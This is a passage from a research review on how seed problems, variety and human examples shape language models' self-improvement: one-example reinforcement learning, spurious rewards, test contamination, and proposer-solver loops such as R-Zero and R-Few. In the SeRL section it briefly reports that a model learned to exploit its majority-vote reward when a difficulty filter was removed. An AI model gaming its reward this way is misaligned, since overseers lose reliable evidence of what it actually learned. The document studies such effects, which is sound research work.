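Tan and colleagues' results seem to contradict the cross-domain study. Mathematics training barely changed their models' scores on code and science, and it made some of the larger models worse at logic puzzles. The difficulty of the problems may explain part of the disagreement. When the cross-domain team trained one model on all their mathematics problems and another on a harder selection, the second model scored higher on the AIME (21.7% against 15.8%) but much lower on HumanEval, an easy programming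 test (73.1% against 82.3%). Tan and colleagues took their problems from that harder selection. The cross-domain study also reports each model at its best point in training, so its results don't show later declines.

Training on a mixture of all six fields matched or beat training on a single field in most tests. The mixture had 18,000 problems in total, including the same 3,000 from the field being tested, so adding problems from other fields usually did no harm. This is a strong argument that a general-purpose seed set should include some problems from every field that pretraining covers poorly, even if that leaves fewer from the fields it covers well.

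Mixing difficulties can also help within one field. In *Learning from Less* (2026), models trained on counting problems for 300 steps. Models that saw only easy problems needed 500 problems to do as well on easy questions as a model trained on 100 problems of mixed difficulty.

### Measuring variety by what the model would learn

Names of fields are a crude measure of variety, and similarity of wording or subject may miss what matters. Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, compare training examples by their gradients, the directions in which they would move a model's parameters. Write l(z) for the model's error on an example z. Training on z reduces the error on a test item z′ by an amount roughly proportional to

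∇l(z) · ∇l(z′),

so an example helps most with tests whose gradients point the same way. If nobody knows what the tests will be, it makes sense to choose examples whose gradients point in many different directions.

G-Vendi is the Vendi score computed from the similarity between the problems' gradients. The gradients come from a small model with half a billion parameters, and a random projection shortens each one to 1,024 numbers while roughly preserving their similarities. Two algebra problems about different subjects count as near-duplicates if they would change the model in the same way.

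To test G-Vendi as a measure of variety, Jung and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter model write 1.5 million mathematics problems with solutions, imitating five examples at a time from GSM8K and MATH. They did the same for a task about whether one sentence follows from another. They drew 300 training sets of controlled size from these pools, fine-tuned a small model on each and tested it on benchmarks unlike the seeds. Among sets of 100,000 examples, the rank correlation between G-Vendi and the test results was about 0.90 for mathematics and 0.89 for the sentence task. The correlations for a Vendi score based on the meaning of the text were 0.75 and 0.84. Sets of 10,000 varied examples often beat less varied sets of 100,000. On held-out problems from GSM8K and MATH, though, size mattered more than variety.

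In one side experiment, Jung and colleagues came close to varying the seeds alone. They generated two sets of 100,000 problems each, one from 10,000 seed problems and 100 personas (short descriptions of a person, which the generator uses as a theme), and the other from 100 seed problems and 10,000 personas. They then trained models on samples of 10,000 or 50,000 problems from each set.

| Seeds and personas | Score, 10,000 examples | Score, 50,000 examples | G-Vendi, 10,000 examples | Meaning-based Vendi, 10,000 examples |
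|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 seeds, 100 personas | 54.8 | 63.5 | 63.2 | 22.0 |
| 100 seeds, 10,000 personas | 38.2 | 42.1 | 51.9 | 24.5 |

Models trained on 10,000 examples from the large seed set scored much higher than models trained on five times as many from the small one, so expanding the small set with new themes evidently did not make up for the missing seeds. The experiment doesn't show whether the number of seeds or their breadth was responsible, because the larger sample was also broader, and the personas changed in the opposite direction. It is still some of the most direct evidence that seeds matter even after a model has expanded them.

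The meaning-based score also ranked the two sets in the wrong order. This is a reason for caution about the meaning-based Vendi scores of seed-based generators such as Self-Instruct, because a set can cover many subjects but require only a few kinds of reasoning.

Jung and colleagues used the measure to generate new problems. Their program groups existing problems by gradient, generates new ones and keeps only those that fall into sparse groups. This method kept improving the model up to about a million examples, while ordinary generation stopped helping early.

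### Different solutions to the same problem

A problem set can also vary in its solutions. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) trained a model on its own solutions to GSM8K problems before reinforcement learning. One version was trained on 16 approaches to each of 463 problems, or 7,408 solutions in total, and the other on the same number of solutions, each to a different problem. After reinforcement learning, the version with fewer problems scored about 7% higher in relative terms. GSM8K problems are fairly similar to one another, so using fewer problems with more approaches to each may do less harm there than it would elsewhere.

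Sampling more solutions adds some of this variety by chance. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) identified 138 methods across solutions to mathematics problems. Increasing the number of solutions per problem from one to eight covered more of the rare methods, and models fine-tuned on the larger sets used rare methods more often.

Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, ask the model directly for varied solutions. Before solving a programming problem, the model plans several approaches, either as a list with estimated probabilities or as different paths through a decision tree. It then writes a solution for each plan, as if it had thought of the approach itself. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had solved each training problem at most twice in 64 attempts. With four attempts at each of 1,833 such problems, the tree method solved 155 and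 ordinary sampling solved 42.

Gurung and colleagues fine-tuned the model on its own solutions and tested it on equally hard problems from two held-out benchmarks. The table gives average pass@64.

| Training solutions | After fine-tuning (%) | After further reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 11.4 |
| Correct, 4 ordinary attempts | 5.2 | 10.9 |
| Correct, 64 ordinary attempts | 6.5 | – |
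| Correct, 4 attempts from the tree | 15.5 | 18.0 |
| Correct, 4 attempts from the list | 17.5 | 16.0 |
| Incorrect, 4 attempts from the tree | 12.8 | – |
| Incorrect, 4 attempts from the list | 14.8 | – |

The planned approaches helped far more than extra sampling. Fine-tuning on the 4-billion-parameter model's own varied solutions beat fine-tuning on ordinary solutions from a 235-billion-parameter model. But the success rate on a single attempt at these problems stayed below 2% after fine-tuning.

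The rows for incorrect solutions are the most surprising, and Gurung and colleagues conclude that variety can matter more than correctness. This is hard to judge on the programming task because the sets of incorrect solutions were probably far larger than the set of correct solutions from ordinary sampling, which had at most 168 because four attempts per problem solved only 42 problems. A second task, planning the next passage of a story, gives a fairer comparison because the researchers used training sets of the same size. With eight plans per passage, the model trained on the worst plans from the tree found a good one for 7.5% of passages, compared with 6.8% for the model trained on ordinary samples and 10.6% for the one trained on the best plans from the tree. Training on the worst plans still worked better than training on ordinary samples, but only slightly, and quality clearly matters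 as well.

In experiments by Rahman and colleagues, the Llama models gave more varied answers than Qwen throughout training, but they generalized worse and their reasoning often did not support their answers. Varied answers are probably useful only when they reflect different reasonable approaches to the problem.

### Repeated loops and single rounds

The findings on repetition and on transfer between fields apply directly to self-improvement loops because they come from reinforcement learning, in which the updated model keeps trying the problems. The string-rewriting networks and the models in the G-Vendi tests were trained once, on examples that a program or a larger model had written. The main result on varied solutions comes from one round of self-training.

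The early advantage of a varied set of examples might fade over many rounds of training, as the model's own new attempts supply the variety that a narrower set lacked. Training could also concentrate the model on the few approaches that already work, so that a narrow start does more harm with each round. When Gurung and colleagues continued training with reinforcement learning, the tree method's lead over ordinary sampling shrank from about 10 points to 7. In a second model, Nemotron 3 Nano, all the starting points ended up at similar levels, though the varied ones got there sooner. These results hint that varied solutions may help partly by speeding up learning.

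The loops mostly trained on a fixed list of problems, so their tolerance of repetition doesn't show that a few hundred seeds are enough when the model must also write new problems from them. The comparison of 100 seeds with 10,000 suggests they aren't, but in that comparison a separate, much larger model wrote the problems, and it wasn't trained on the results.

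## Gains from a handful of problems, and what explains them

A single mathematics problem can be enough to double a model's test scores. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on one problem, and it did about as well on six mathematics tests as a copy trained on 1,209 problems. This is the strongest evidence that seeds matter little. The usual explanation is elicitation, meaning that training draws out abilities the model already had from pretraining instead of teaching it new ones. Part of the gain may not reflect ability, because the untrained model often failed to present its answers properly and had probably already seen some of the test questions.

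### One problem against 1,209

In the problem, the pressure P of wind on a sail varies jointly with the sail's area A and the cube of the wind's speed V. At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds, and the task is to find the wind speed that produces 32 pounds on 4 square feet. With P = kAV³, the first case gives k = 1/256, so V³ = 2,048 and V is about 12.7. The recorded answer is 12.8, which is slightly wrong.

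Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B usually got the algebra right and had trouble only with the cube root. It answered 12.7 in about 58% of 128 attempts and 12.8 in about 6%. Wang and colleagues filled each training batch with 128 copies of the problem and had the model attempt each copy eight times, for up to 2,000 steps. That is up to about two million attempts, so training on a single problem did not save computation.

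| Training problems | MATH-500 (%) | Average of six tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| The sail problem | 72.8 | 35.0 |
| A geometry problem | 73.6 | 35.7 |
| Both | 74.8 | 36.6 |
| 1,209 problems from DeepScaleR | 73.6 | 35.9 |

Each trained score comes from whichever saved version of the model did best on the tests, which probably flatters all the runs somewhat.

To find the sail problem, the team first trained a model on all 1,209 problems and ranked them by how much the model's success rate on each one varied during training. The sail problem came first, but most of the others the team tested also produced large gains. Of 14 problems tried one at a time, from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking, 12 raised the MATH-500 score by 28 to 38 points. The subject of the problem mattered little. One precalculus problem raised the score on number theory to 82.3%, while one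 of the number theory problems raised it to only 66.1%.

The other two problems almost never earned a reward, one because its stored answer was wrong and the other because it was too hard. Training on them still raised the score by 18 and 9 points. With so few rewards, most of the gain probably came from the entropy bonus, a part of the training objective that encourages varied output. When Wang and colleagues trained with this bonus alone, the MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 63.4% within 20 steps, before the output became random.

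The stored answer did affect the score, though. When the stored answer to the sail problem was 12.7 or 12.8, the best MATH-500 score was 73.4% or 74.8%. When it was a huge number that the model never guessed, the best score was 64.4%. When it was 4, a wrong answer that the model could learn to give, the best score was 57.0%.

### The same problem on other models

How much of the full set's benefit one problem provides depends on the model. These are average scores on the six tests:

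| Model | Untrained (%) | 1 problem (%) | 4 problems (%) | 16 problems (%) | 1,209 problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 36.0 | – | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 16.5 | 21.0 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 46.8 | 47.9 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 | – | 19.8 |

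For the two Qwen2.5-Math models, which had extra pretraining on mathematics, the sail problem alone produced 87% to 95% of the gain from 1,209 problems. For the other three models, it produced about 60% to 65%. This difference would be expected if the gains come from elicitation, since a model that already knows more mathematics should need less prompting to use it. Llama gained little from any of the sets, and its training was unstable.

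Sixteen problems nearly closed the gap for the general Qwen model and the DeepSeek model. Choosing the problems by the ranking helped a little. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 16 top-ranked problems gave an average of 42.5%, compared with 40.2% for 16 random ones.

### Improvement after the problem is solved

Within 100 steps, the model solved the sail problem on nearly every attempt, but its average test score rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With the geometry problem, the average rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

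GRPO learns nothing when every attempt succeeds, so Wang and colleagues attribute the continued gains to the entropy bonus. It keeps the output varied enough to produce an occasional wrong answer. Without the bonus, test scores improved little after about step 150.

By step 1,860, the model's answer to the sail problem was a correct calculation mixed with gibberish in several languages. Its answers to test problems were still readable, and it scored 74% on MATH-500. Wang and colleagues suggest that at this stage the model tries new ways of answering, and the reward discourages those that stop it from solving the training problem. Another result fits this hypothesis. When the team reduced the problem to its hardest step, finding the cube root of 2,048, the average score reached only 30.0%, perhaps because there was less reasoning to vary.

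### How much of the gain is formatting?

The untrained model often failed to finish its answers. Only 60% of its responses on MATH-500 contained the box required for the final answer, and about 40% ended in repetition. To measure how much this mattered, Wang and colleagues trained the model on the sail problem with a reward for any answer the checker could parse, right or wrong.

| Reward | MATH-500 (%) | Average of six tests (%) |
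|---|---|---|
| No training | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| Any readable answer | 65.4 | 29.2 |
| The stored answer | 72.8 | 35.0 |

Learning to give a readable answer could therefore account for about 80% of the gain on MATH-500 and two thirds of the average gain. The proportions are similar for training on all 1,209 problems. Most of what the model learned from the larger set could also be learned from one problem, which helps explain why one problem could match the full set.

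Another language model looked for correct answers anywhere in the untrained model's responses and found almost exactly as many as the checker, so the untrained model was not simply writing correct answers outside the box. Training increased the number of correct answers, possibly because the model more often reached an answer before it started repeating itself.

For the larger model, prompting with the sail problem worked nearly as well as training on it. Wang and colleagues put the problem and a model-written solution into the prompt of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and its MATH-500 score rose from 51.0% to 75.4% without training. Training on the problem raised the score to 79.2%, while prompting with Qwen's own four standard examples raised it to only 59.2%.

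Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, report starting scores well below those in Qwen's official releases or in standardized evaluations. In quite a few cases, they say, the trained model does worse than a properly tested starting model. They compared published scores instead of rerunning the models, and acknowledge that some official scores used example prompts that the papers did not. Still, if better prompting or settings can reproduce a gain, it is poor evidence of new reasoning ability. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) also found that many recent conclusions about mathematical reasoning did not hold up under careful re-evaluation.

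### A thousand worked solutions: s1 and LIMO

Two other well-known papers use small sets of problems with long written solutions. *s1* (2025) selects 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,000, and *LIMO* (2025) uses fewer than 1,000. Both fine-tune a model on solutions that stronger models wrote, so neither is a self-improvement loop.

According to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), fine-tuning s1 took about seven GPU-hours and cost a few tens of dollars. The s1 team chose its questions for quality, difficulty and diversity. It removed about an eighth of the pool for faults such as missing images, and treated questions with longer solutions as harder. After comparing its selection with others, the team concluded that performance drops if any of the three criteria is missing. Choosing the right problems therefore seems to matter more for s1 than in one-example reinforcement learning,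 where most problems worked.

A thousand long solutions also contain far more information than a thousand questions with answers. A right-or-wrong reward gives the model at most one bit of information per attempt, while a long solution shows every step. In s1, a Gemini model supplied those steps, so the small number of questions is weak evidence about how much the student model could have learned from its own attempts.

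### Random rewards and wrong answers

If training mostly draws out what a model already knows, the rewards may not need to be correct. The random rewards mentioned earlier were one of several kinds that Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tried on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Chandak and colleagues quote these gains on MATH-500 from an early summary of the work:

| What earned the reward | Gain (points) |
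|---|---|
| The correct answer | 28.8 |
| The model's own most common answer | 26.5 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.6 |
| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 24.4 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| A properly formatted answer | 16.4 |

Training on one problem with a correct answer raised MATH-500 scores about as much as training on a full set with incorrect answers. Incorrect answers can't teach a model correct mathematics, so a gain of this size is weak evidence that the one problem taught the model any. Llama and OLMo models often gained nothing from rewards based on incorrect answers.

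Random rewards can still push a model in a consistent direction because of clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far each token's probability can move in one update. *Reasoning or Memorization?* gives an example with a limit of 20% either way, so a token with a probability of 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6. Random rewards have no effect on average within those limits, and clipping pulls the probability back if it goes outside them. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which a probability can't reach. Clipping can then pull the probability up if it falls below the lower limit of 0.68, but never down, so the average push is upward. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already favours.

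Researchers disagree about what this strengthens in Qwen. Shao and colleagues point to the model's habit of reasoning in code without running it, which appeared in 65% of answers before training with spurious rewards and over 90% after. *Reasoning or Memorization?* argues that the training mainly helps the model retrieve test answers it has memorised.

### Tests that the model had seen before

*Reasoning or Memorization?* tested whether models had memorised test problems by giving them the beginning of each one and asking them to continue. Qwen2.5-7B completed a MATH-500 question about powers of 2 word for word from the opening "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", then answered it correctly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct over half of the MATH-500 questions from the first 60% of their text, but none of the questions in LiveMathBench, which was released after the model.

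These rates can be compared with Wang and colleagues' results for the same model, though the two studies may not have used exactly the same AMC questions.

| Test | Questions reconstructed (%) | Score, untrained (%) | Score, trained on the sail problem (%) | Score, sail problem in the prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 51.0 | 79.2 | 75.4 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 35.3 | 60.3 | 48.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 12.1 | 23.8 | 15.8 |
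| Minerva | 0.4 | 11.0 | 27.9 | 30.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 10.8 | 13.3 |

The Minerva score more than doubled even though the model could reconstruct almost none of the test's questions, so memorised answers probably don't explain the whole effect. But training on the problem beat showing it in the prompt only on the three tests with clear signs of memorisation. This pattern is suggestive at best, since each AIME has only 30 questions and a gap of 2.5 points is less than one question.

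*Reasoning or Memorization?* also tested the rewards on problems that no model could have seen. A program generated random arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps, and the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them at each length. Long decimal answers are nearly impossible to match exactly, so the reward gave partial credit for close answers. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards produced no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

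The paper concludes that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the gains from spurious rewards. The experiment doesn't fully establish this, because long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in more than novelty. For example, a habit of reasoning in code without running it might help with one and not the other. Fresh competition problems are a fairer test, and the evidence from them also favours contamination. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025.

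*Checking the Checkers* still calls the question open, partly because the studies use different prompts, clipping and models. It describes a third explanation, that stronger models benefit more. It also cites evidence that clipping has too small an effect to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family improve too. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives a mathematical account of how spurious rewards could help for reasons other than contamination.

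### Results from 2026

Newer Qwen models show a similar pattern. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's accuracy across six tests rose substantially after training with incorrect rewards, while the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2 stayed low. The paper treats this as strong initial evidence of contamination, although a stronger model might respond the same way for other reasons. Training also helped Qwen3-8B complete partial questions less than it had helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so memorised answers may account for less of the newer model's gains.

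*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends one-example training beyond mathematics. Training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology, and a synthetic problem that combined several disciplines worked better than any natural one. The paper reports better results than with larger datasets and attributes them to the range of skills the problem requires. But elicitation of knowledge the model already had could also produce such broad improvement, because one problem can't contain much physics, chemistry and biology.

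*Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement* (2026) found that training sets of different sizes led to similar accuracy on MATH and Minerva, except for the set of eight problems, which led to lower accuracy. This fits the earlier finding by Rahman and colleagues that eight problems were enough for Qwen models in mathematics but not for Llama models. Whether a handful of problems is enough evidently depends on the model and the subject.

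### Few seeds, but a great deal of human material

The sail problem is a short paragraph and a number, while the Qwen models learned from as many as 36 trillion tokens in pretraining, according to *Reasoning or Memorization?*. The paper also reports that the models gave coherent solutions, some with valid code, when shown only part of a question, which suggests that the pretraining data included test problems with worked solutions. Wang and colleagues themselves say that one example adds almost no knowledge and that the base model already had the reasoning ability.

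Choosing the seeds also uses human material. Wang and colleagues ranked 1,209 problems to find the sail problem, and the s1 team started with 59,000 questions. A loop with one seed therefore shows that a well-prepared model needs little new human material to improve on familiar kinds of problem, but not that a model could reach the same level with little human material overall.

### Telling elicitation from new learning

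A higher score can come from recalling answers, from using an old skill more reliably, or from learning a new skill. Several observations would help to tell these apart:

| Observation | Recalled answers | Old skill | New skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gain carries over to problems written after pretraining | no | yes | yes |
| A good prompt gives most of the gain without training | possibly | yes | no |
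| The untrained model solves the same problems in enough attempts | yes | yes | no |
| Many varied seeds do much better than a few | no | no | yes |

Wang and colleagues' results mostly suggest a skill the model already had, with some recall on the older tests. The arithmetic experiment gives a better hint of new learning. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the untrained model's best of 16 attempts, apparently by extending its skill at single steps to long calculations. Llama did not. But 16 attempts is a low bar, and the run used 700 fresh problems rather than one.

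*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that a model can get better at returning an answer without getting better at solving new problems. To rule that out, researchers could take a base model with public pretraining data and choose a skill that the data don't cover. They would train copies on one problem, on a thousand, and on a thousand with random rewards, then test them all on newly written problems. If elicitation explains the gains, training on one problem and training with random rewards should both fail. If one problem worked as well as a thousand for this skill, there would be much stronger evidence that seeds matter little.

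## Loops that write their own problems, with and without human examples

The idea of a program that finds its own mathematical problems dates from around 1976, when Douglas Lenat completed AM, which invented mathematical concepts and looked for patterns in them. AM started with about a hundred concepts that Lenat chose, such as sets and equality, and a few hundred rules of thumb for altering concepts and judging which were interesting. It reached the natural numbers, the primes and Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes), but produced little of value after that.

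Lenat and John Seely Brown gave the reasons in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984). AM stored each concept as a short program in Lisp, whose basic operations suit elementary mathematics, so a small change to a program often produced another meaningful concept. As AM moved away from its starting concepts, the programs grew longer and small changes rarely produced anything meaningful. AM's rules of thumb also worked better for sets than for the newer concepts. Much of AM's apparent creativity came from Lenat's choice of language and starting points.

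Recent loops start from a pretrained language model instead of hand-chosen concepts. A proposer writes problems, a solver attempts them, and training rewards the proposer for problems of suitable difficulty.

### How the proposer earns its reward

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single model in both roles, using only three types of task, all about short Python programs. Suppose a program squares a number and adds up the digits of the result, so that 12 becomes 144 and then 9.

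- Deduction gives the solver the program and the input 12, and asks for the output.
- Abduction gives it the program and the output 9, and asks for an input that produces it. Both 12 and 3 are correct.
- Induction gives it pairs of inputs and outputs, such as 12 and 9 or 5 and 7, and asks for a program that fits them.

One round goes as follows.

1. The model reads a task type and a few of its own earlier tasks, and writes a new task that differs from them.
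2. Python runs the new program to find the right answer. If the program fails, the loop discards the task.
3. The model attempts the task several times, and Python checks each attempt.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model for both roles.

If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 if s is 0 or 1.

Zhao and colleagues describe the aim as moderate difficulty, but the formula pays most for tasks that the solver almost always fails.

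R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues introduced later in 2025, trains two copies of a model in turn, one as proposer and one as solver. Its questions are in ordinary language, so no program can work out the answers. The solver's most common answer serves as the correct one instead. If p is the share of attempts that give this answer, the proposer's reward, as Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, write it, is

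r = 1 − 2|p − ½| − λ × (repetition penalty).

To calculate the penalty, the loop groups the questions in a batch by how much wording they share. Each question's penalty is its group's share of the batch multiplied by a weight, λ. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) gives λ as 1, so if 100 of 500 questions are near-copies, each of them gets a penalty of 0.2.

With eight attempts per problem, the two formulas reward quite different problems:

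| Attempts that succeed or agree | Absolute Zero | R-Zero, before the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

R-Zero's reward for a question peaks when p is one half, which matches the pass rate at which the solver's rewards vary most. However, p measures agreement among the solver's answers, not correctness. If half the attempts give the same wrong answer, the question earns the full reward, and the solver then trains on that answer. A badly worded question can also earn the full reward if the solver reads it in two ways.

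### What "zero data" leaves in

Both methods claim to use no data, which means that people supply no training problems or answers. They still supply a good deal else.

- The base model has read an enormous amount of human mathematics and code.
- Someone wrote the proposer's prompt. In R-Few, a later version of R-Zero, the prompt asks for a problem from any school or university subject that fewer than 30% of college students could solve.
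- People chose the kinds of task, such as Absolute Zero's three types or R-Zero's mathematics questions.
- Absolute Zero begins with one starting program, which simply returns its input. The base model can start the loop without it.

Other loops in this family start from topics. *LongZero* (2026) mentions a method that starts from a single topic prompt, and *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) draws its first questions from a frozen base model, using a written prompt and a predefined list of topics. Although a topic list contains no problems, it determines what the generated problems are about.

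Absolute Zero's combined average in mathematics and programming was 1.8 points above that of the best earlier models trained without demonstrations but with tens of thousands of human-curated examples. It set a record in programming and was competitive in mathematics, although it had practised no mathematics problems. Two versions with 7 billion parameters gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics, while models trained on human-written programming problems gained only 0.65 on average.

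The rival models came from several teams with different training recipes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the problems. The gains also depended heavily on the base model. Versions with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. A base model specialised in code started 3.6 points behind the general one in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead. As with training on one problem, much of the gain could come from eliciting what the models had already learned in pretraining.

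### Loops that keep an anchor

Several loops write their own problems but stay tied to something people wrote.

| Loop | What anchors the problems | Where correct answers come from |
|---|---|---|
| Minimo | axioms | a proof checker |
| Self-play Theorem Prover | existing formal statements | a proof checker |
| SeRL | 500 competition problems | the solver's most common answer |
| SPICE | a collection of documents | the documents |

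Minimo, which Gabriel Poesia and colleagues described in 2024, comes closest to AM. It starts with the axioms of a small field, such as arithmetic or group theory, and a network with no pretraining. The network writes conjectures, tries to prove them, and learns to write ones that are hard but provable. It got substantially better at both conjecturing and proving. Because it had no pretraining, the improvement can't be explained as eliciting abilities it already had. But Minimo worked only in elementary parts of mathematics, far below AlphaProof's level, and people still chose the axioms and the formal language.

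Self-play Theorem Prover, from Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma (2025), starts with a pretrained model and a large public set of Lean statements. The proposer reads an existing statement and writes a related conjecture, and it earns a reward if the prover occasionally proves it. The system proved about twice the share of the original statements that earlier work with expert iteration had. The human statements were both the seeds and the target, so the new conjectures served as intermediate steps toward problems people had already written.

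Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SeRL*, tested whether a small seed set could replace a larger one. They took 500 problems evenly from MATH's difficulty levels and withheld the answers. The model wrote new problems from a mixture of these seeds and its own recent problems. Filters removed problems that were too similar, too long or short, or of unsuitable difficulty. Without the difficulty filter, the model learned to exploit the majority-vote reward. They compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning on all 7,500 MATH training problems and their answers. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500.

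| Training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (%) | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6 | 74.2 |
| 7,500 problems with answers | 49.7 | 74.8 |
| SeRL, one iteration | 48.6 | 74.2 |
| SeRL, three iterations | 52.6 | 75.8 |

Fang and colleagues conclude that SeRL matches training on the full set, but full-set training ran for only one iteration, so the fairest comparison is with SeRL after its first. At that point, full-set training was slightly ahead on four of five mathematics tests for both models. SeRL's later lead may come from the extra training. Gains were also small for the Qwen model, so the methods are hard to tell apart there.

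SPICE uses human-written documents instead of human-written problems. The proposer reads a document and writes a question whose answer is in the text, and the solver has to answer without seeing the document. The proposer's reward is highest when about half the solver's attempts succeed. Because the text supplies both new subject matter and the correct answer, SPICE avoids R-Zero's reliance on agreement. It still draws on a large amount of human writing.

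### R-Few: putting some human questions back

R-Few comes closest to directly testing what human examples add to a loop that can run without them. Yu and colleagues kept R-Zero's basic design and added a random sample of WebInstruct, a set of about 232,000 question-and-answer pairs collected from the web. One version used 1% of the set (about 2,300 questions) and another used 5% (about 11,600).

Each time the proposer writes a question, its prompt includes zero to five randomly chosen human examples. The solver trains on both human and machine-written questions, with extra weight for matching the human answers. The loop keeps only questions of medium difficulty from both sources.

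The table gives averages over nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning. General-Reasoner is a model trained on the whole of WebInstruct.

| Method | Human questions | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | none | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | none | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| SPICE | none, but many documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few, 1% | about 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
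| R-Few, 5% | about 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | about 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

R-Zero, which used no human questions, produced about half of General-Reasoner's gain on the smaller model and about 60% on the larger one. R-Few, which used 5% of General-Reasoner's human questions, produced about 70% of the gain on the smaller model, so the other 95% of the questions still made a clear difference there. On the larger model, R-Few finished slightly ahead of General-Reasoner, but the lead came from AMC, where it scored 7.5 points higher. Their averages on the other eight tests were almost identical.

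SPICE beat the 1% version on both models without using any human questions. Yu and colleagues ran R-Zero themselves but took the figures for SPICE and Absolute Zero from the SPICE report, so small differences between those rows mean little.

The main results do not compare R-Few with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same 2,300 or 11,600 human questions alone. R-Few's solver trained for 100 steps of 512 questions each, or 51,200 in total. Human questions alone could have filled those places if each were repeated about 22 times in the smaller sample or four or five times in the larger, both within the 25 repetitions that Tan and colleagues found harmless. The human questions may therefore have produced most of the improvement, with the loop adding little.

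One ablation gives some support to this suspicion. When Yu and colleagues stopped training the proposer but kept the human examples, the larger model's average math score fell from 71.0 to 68.0. R-Zero, with a trained proposer and no human examples, averaged 67.6. So an untrained proposer with human examples did about as well as a trained one without them, although the human questions given to the solver probably contributed too.

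In another experiment, Yu and colleagues used human-written questions from one field at a time and tested the models on the subjects of MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Questions from a field tended to help most in that field. Mathematics questions helped across the widest range of subjects. Mathematics and physics were strongly linked, as were business and economics. The choice of seeds can therefore affect which subjects this kind of loop improves, even when a model writes most of the problems.

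### How the questions changed during training

Yu and colleagues also tracked how the machine-written questions changed during training. In R-Zero, a score for the variety of two-word sequences fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 steps. It rose again only as the questions became much longer, and longer questions naturally contain more distinct two-word sequences. R-Few's questions stayed at about the same length and variety throughout.

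The generated questions became harder with both methods. The researchers measured difficulty by how often the untrained Qwen3-8B-Base answered the questions incorrectly, using a Gemini model's answers as the reference. They attribute the increase in R-Zero mainly to longer questions and the increase in R-Few to harder reasoning. The measure can't fully separate these causes, because a confusing or unanswerable question would also count as difficult.

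These curves are better evidence for human examples than the final scores, since they show a change in the problems themselves. They also fit the finding by Yu, Mou and colleagues that models usually write less varied queries without seeds. But they don't show how few examples would have been enough. The smallest sample had over 2,000, and a proposer that sees at most five at a time might have needed only 50 in total.

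### Why loops without human examples stall

R-Zero normally runs for three iterations. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran it for 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base. They sampled eight solutions to each of 500 held-out problems at several points:

| Round | Correct in one attempt (%) | Correct at least once in eight (%) | Distinct correct methods per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
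| 2 | 41.6 | 73.8 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 43.0 | 75.4 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3 | 68.6 | 2.1 |
| 15 | 28.9 | 55.6 | 1.4 |

After round 4, the model solved fewer problems and used fewer methods to solve them. This is worse than the usual narrowing under reinforcement learning, where single-attempt accuracy rises while pass@k falls.

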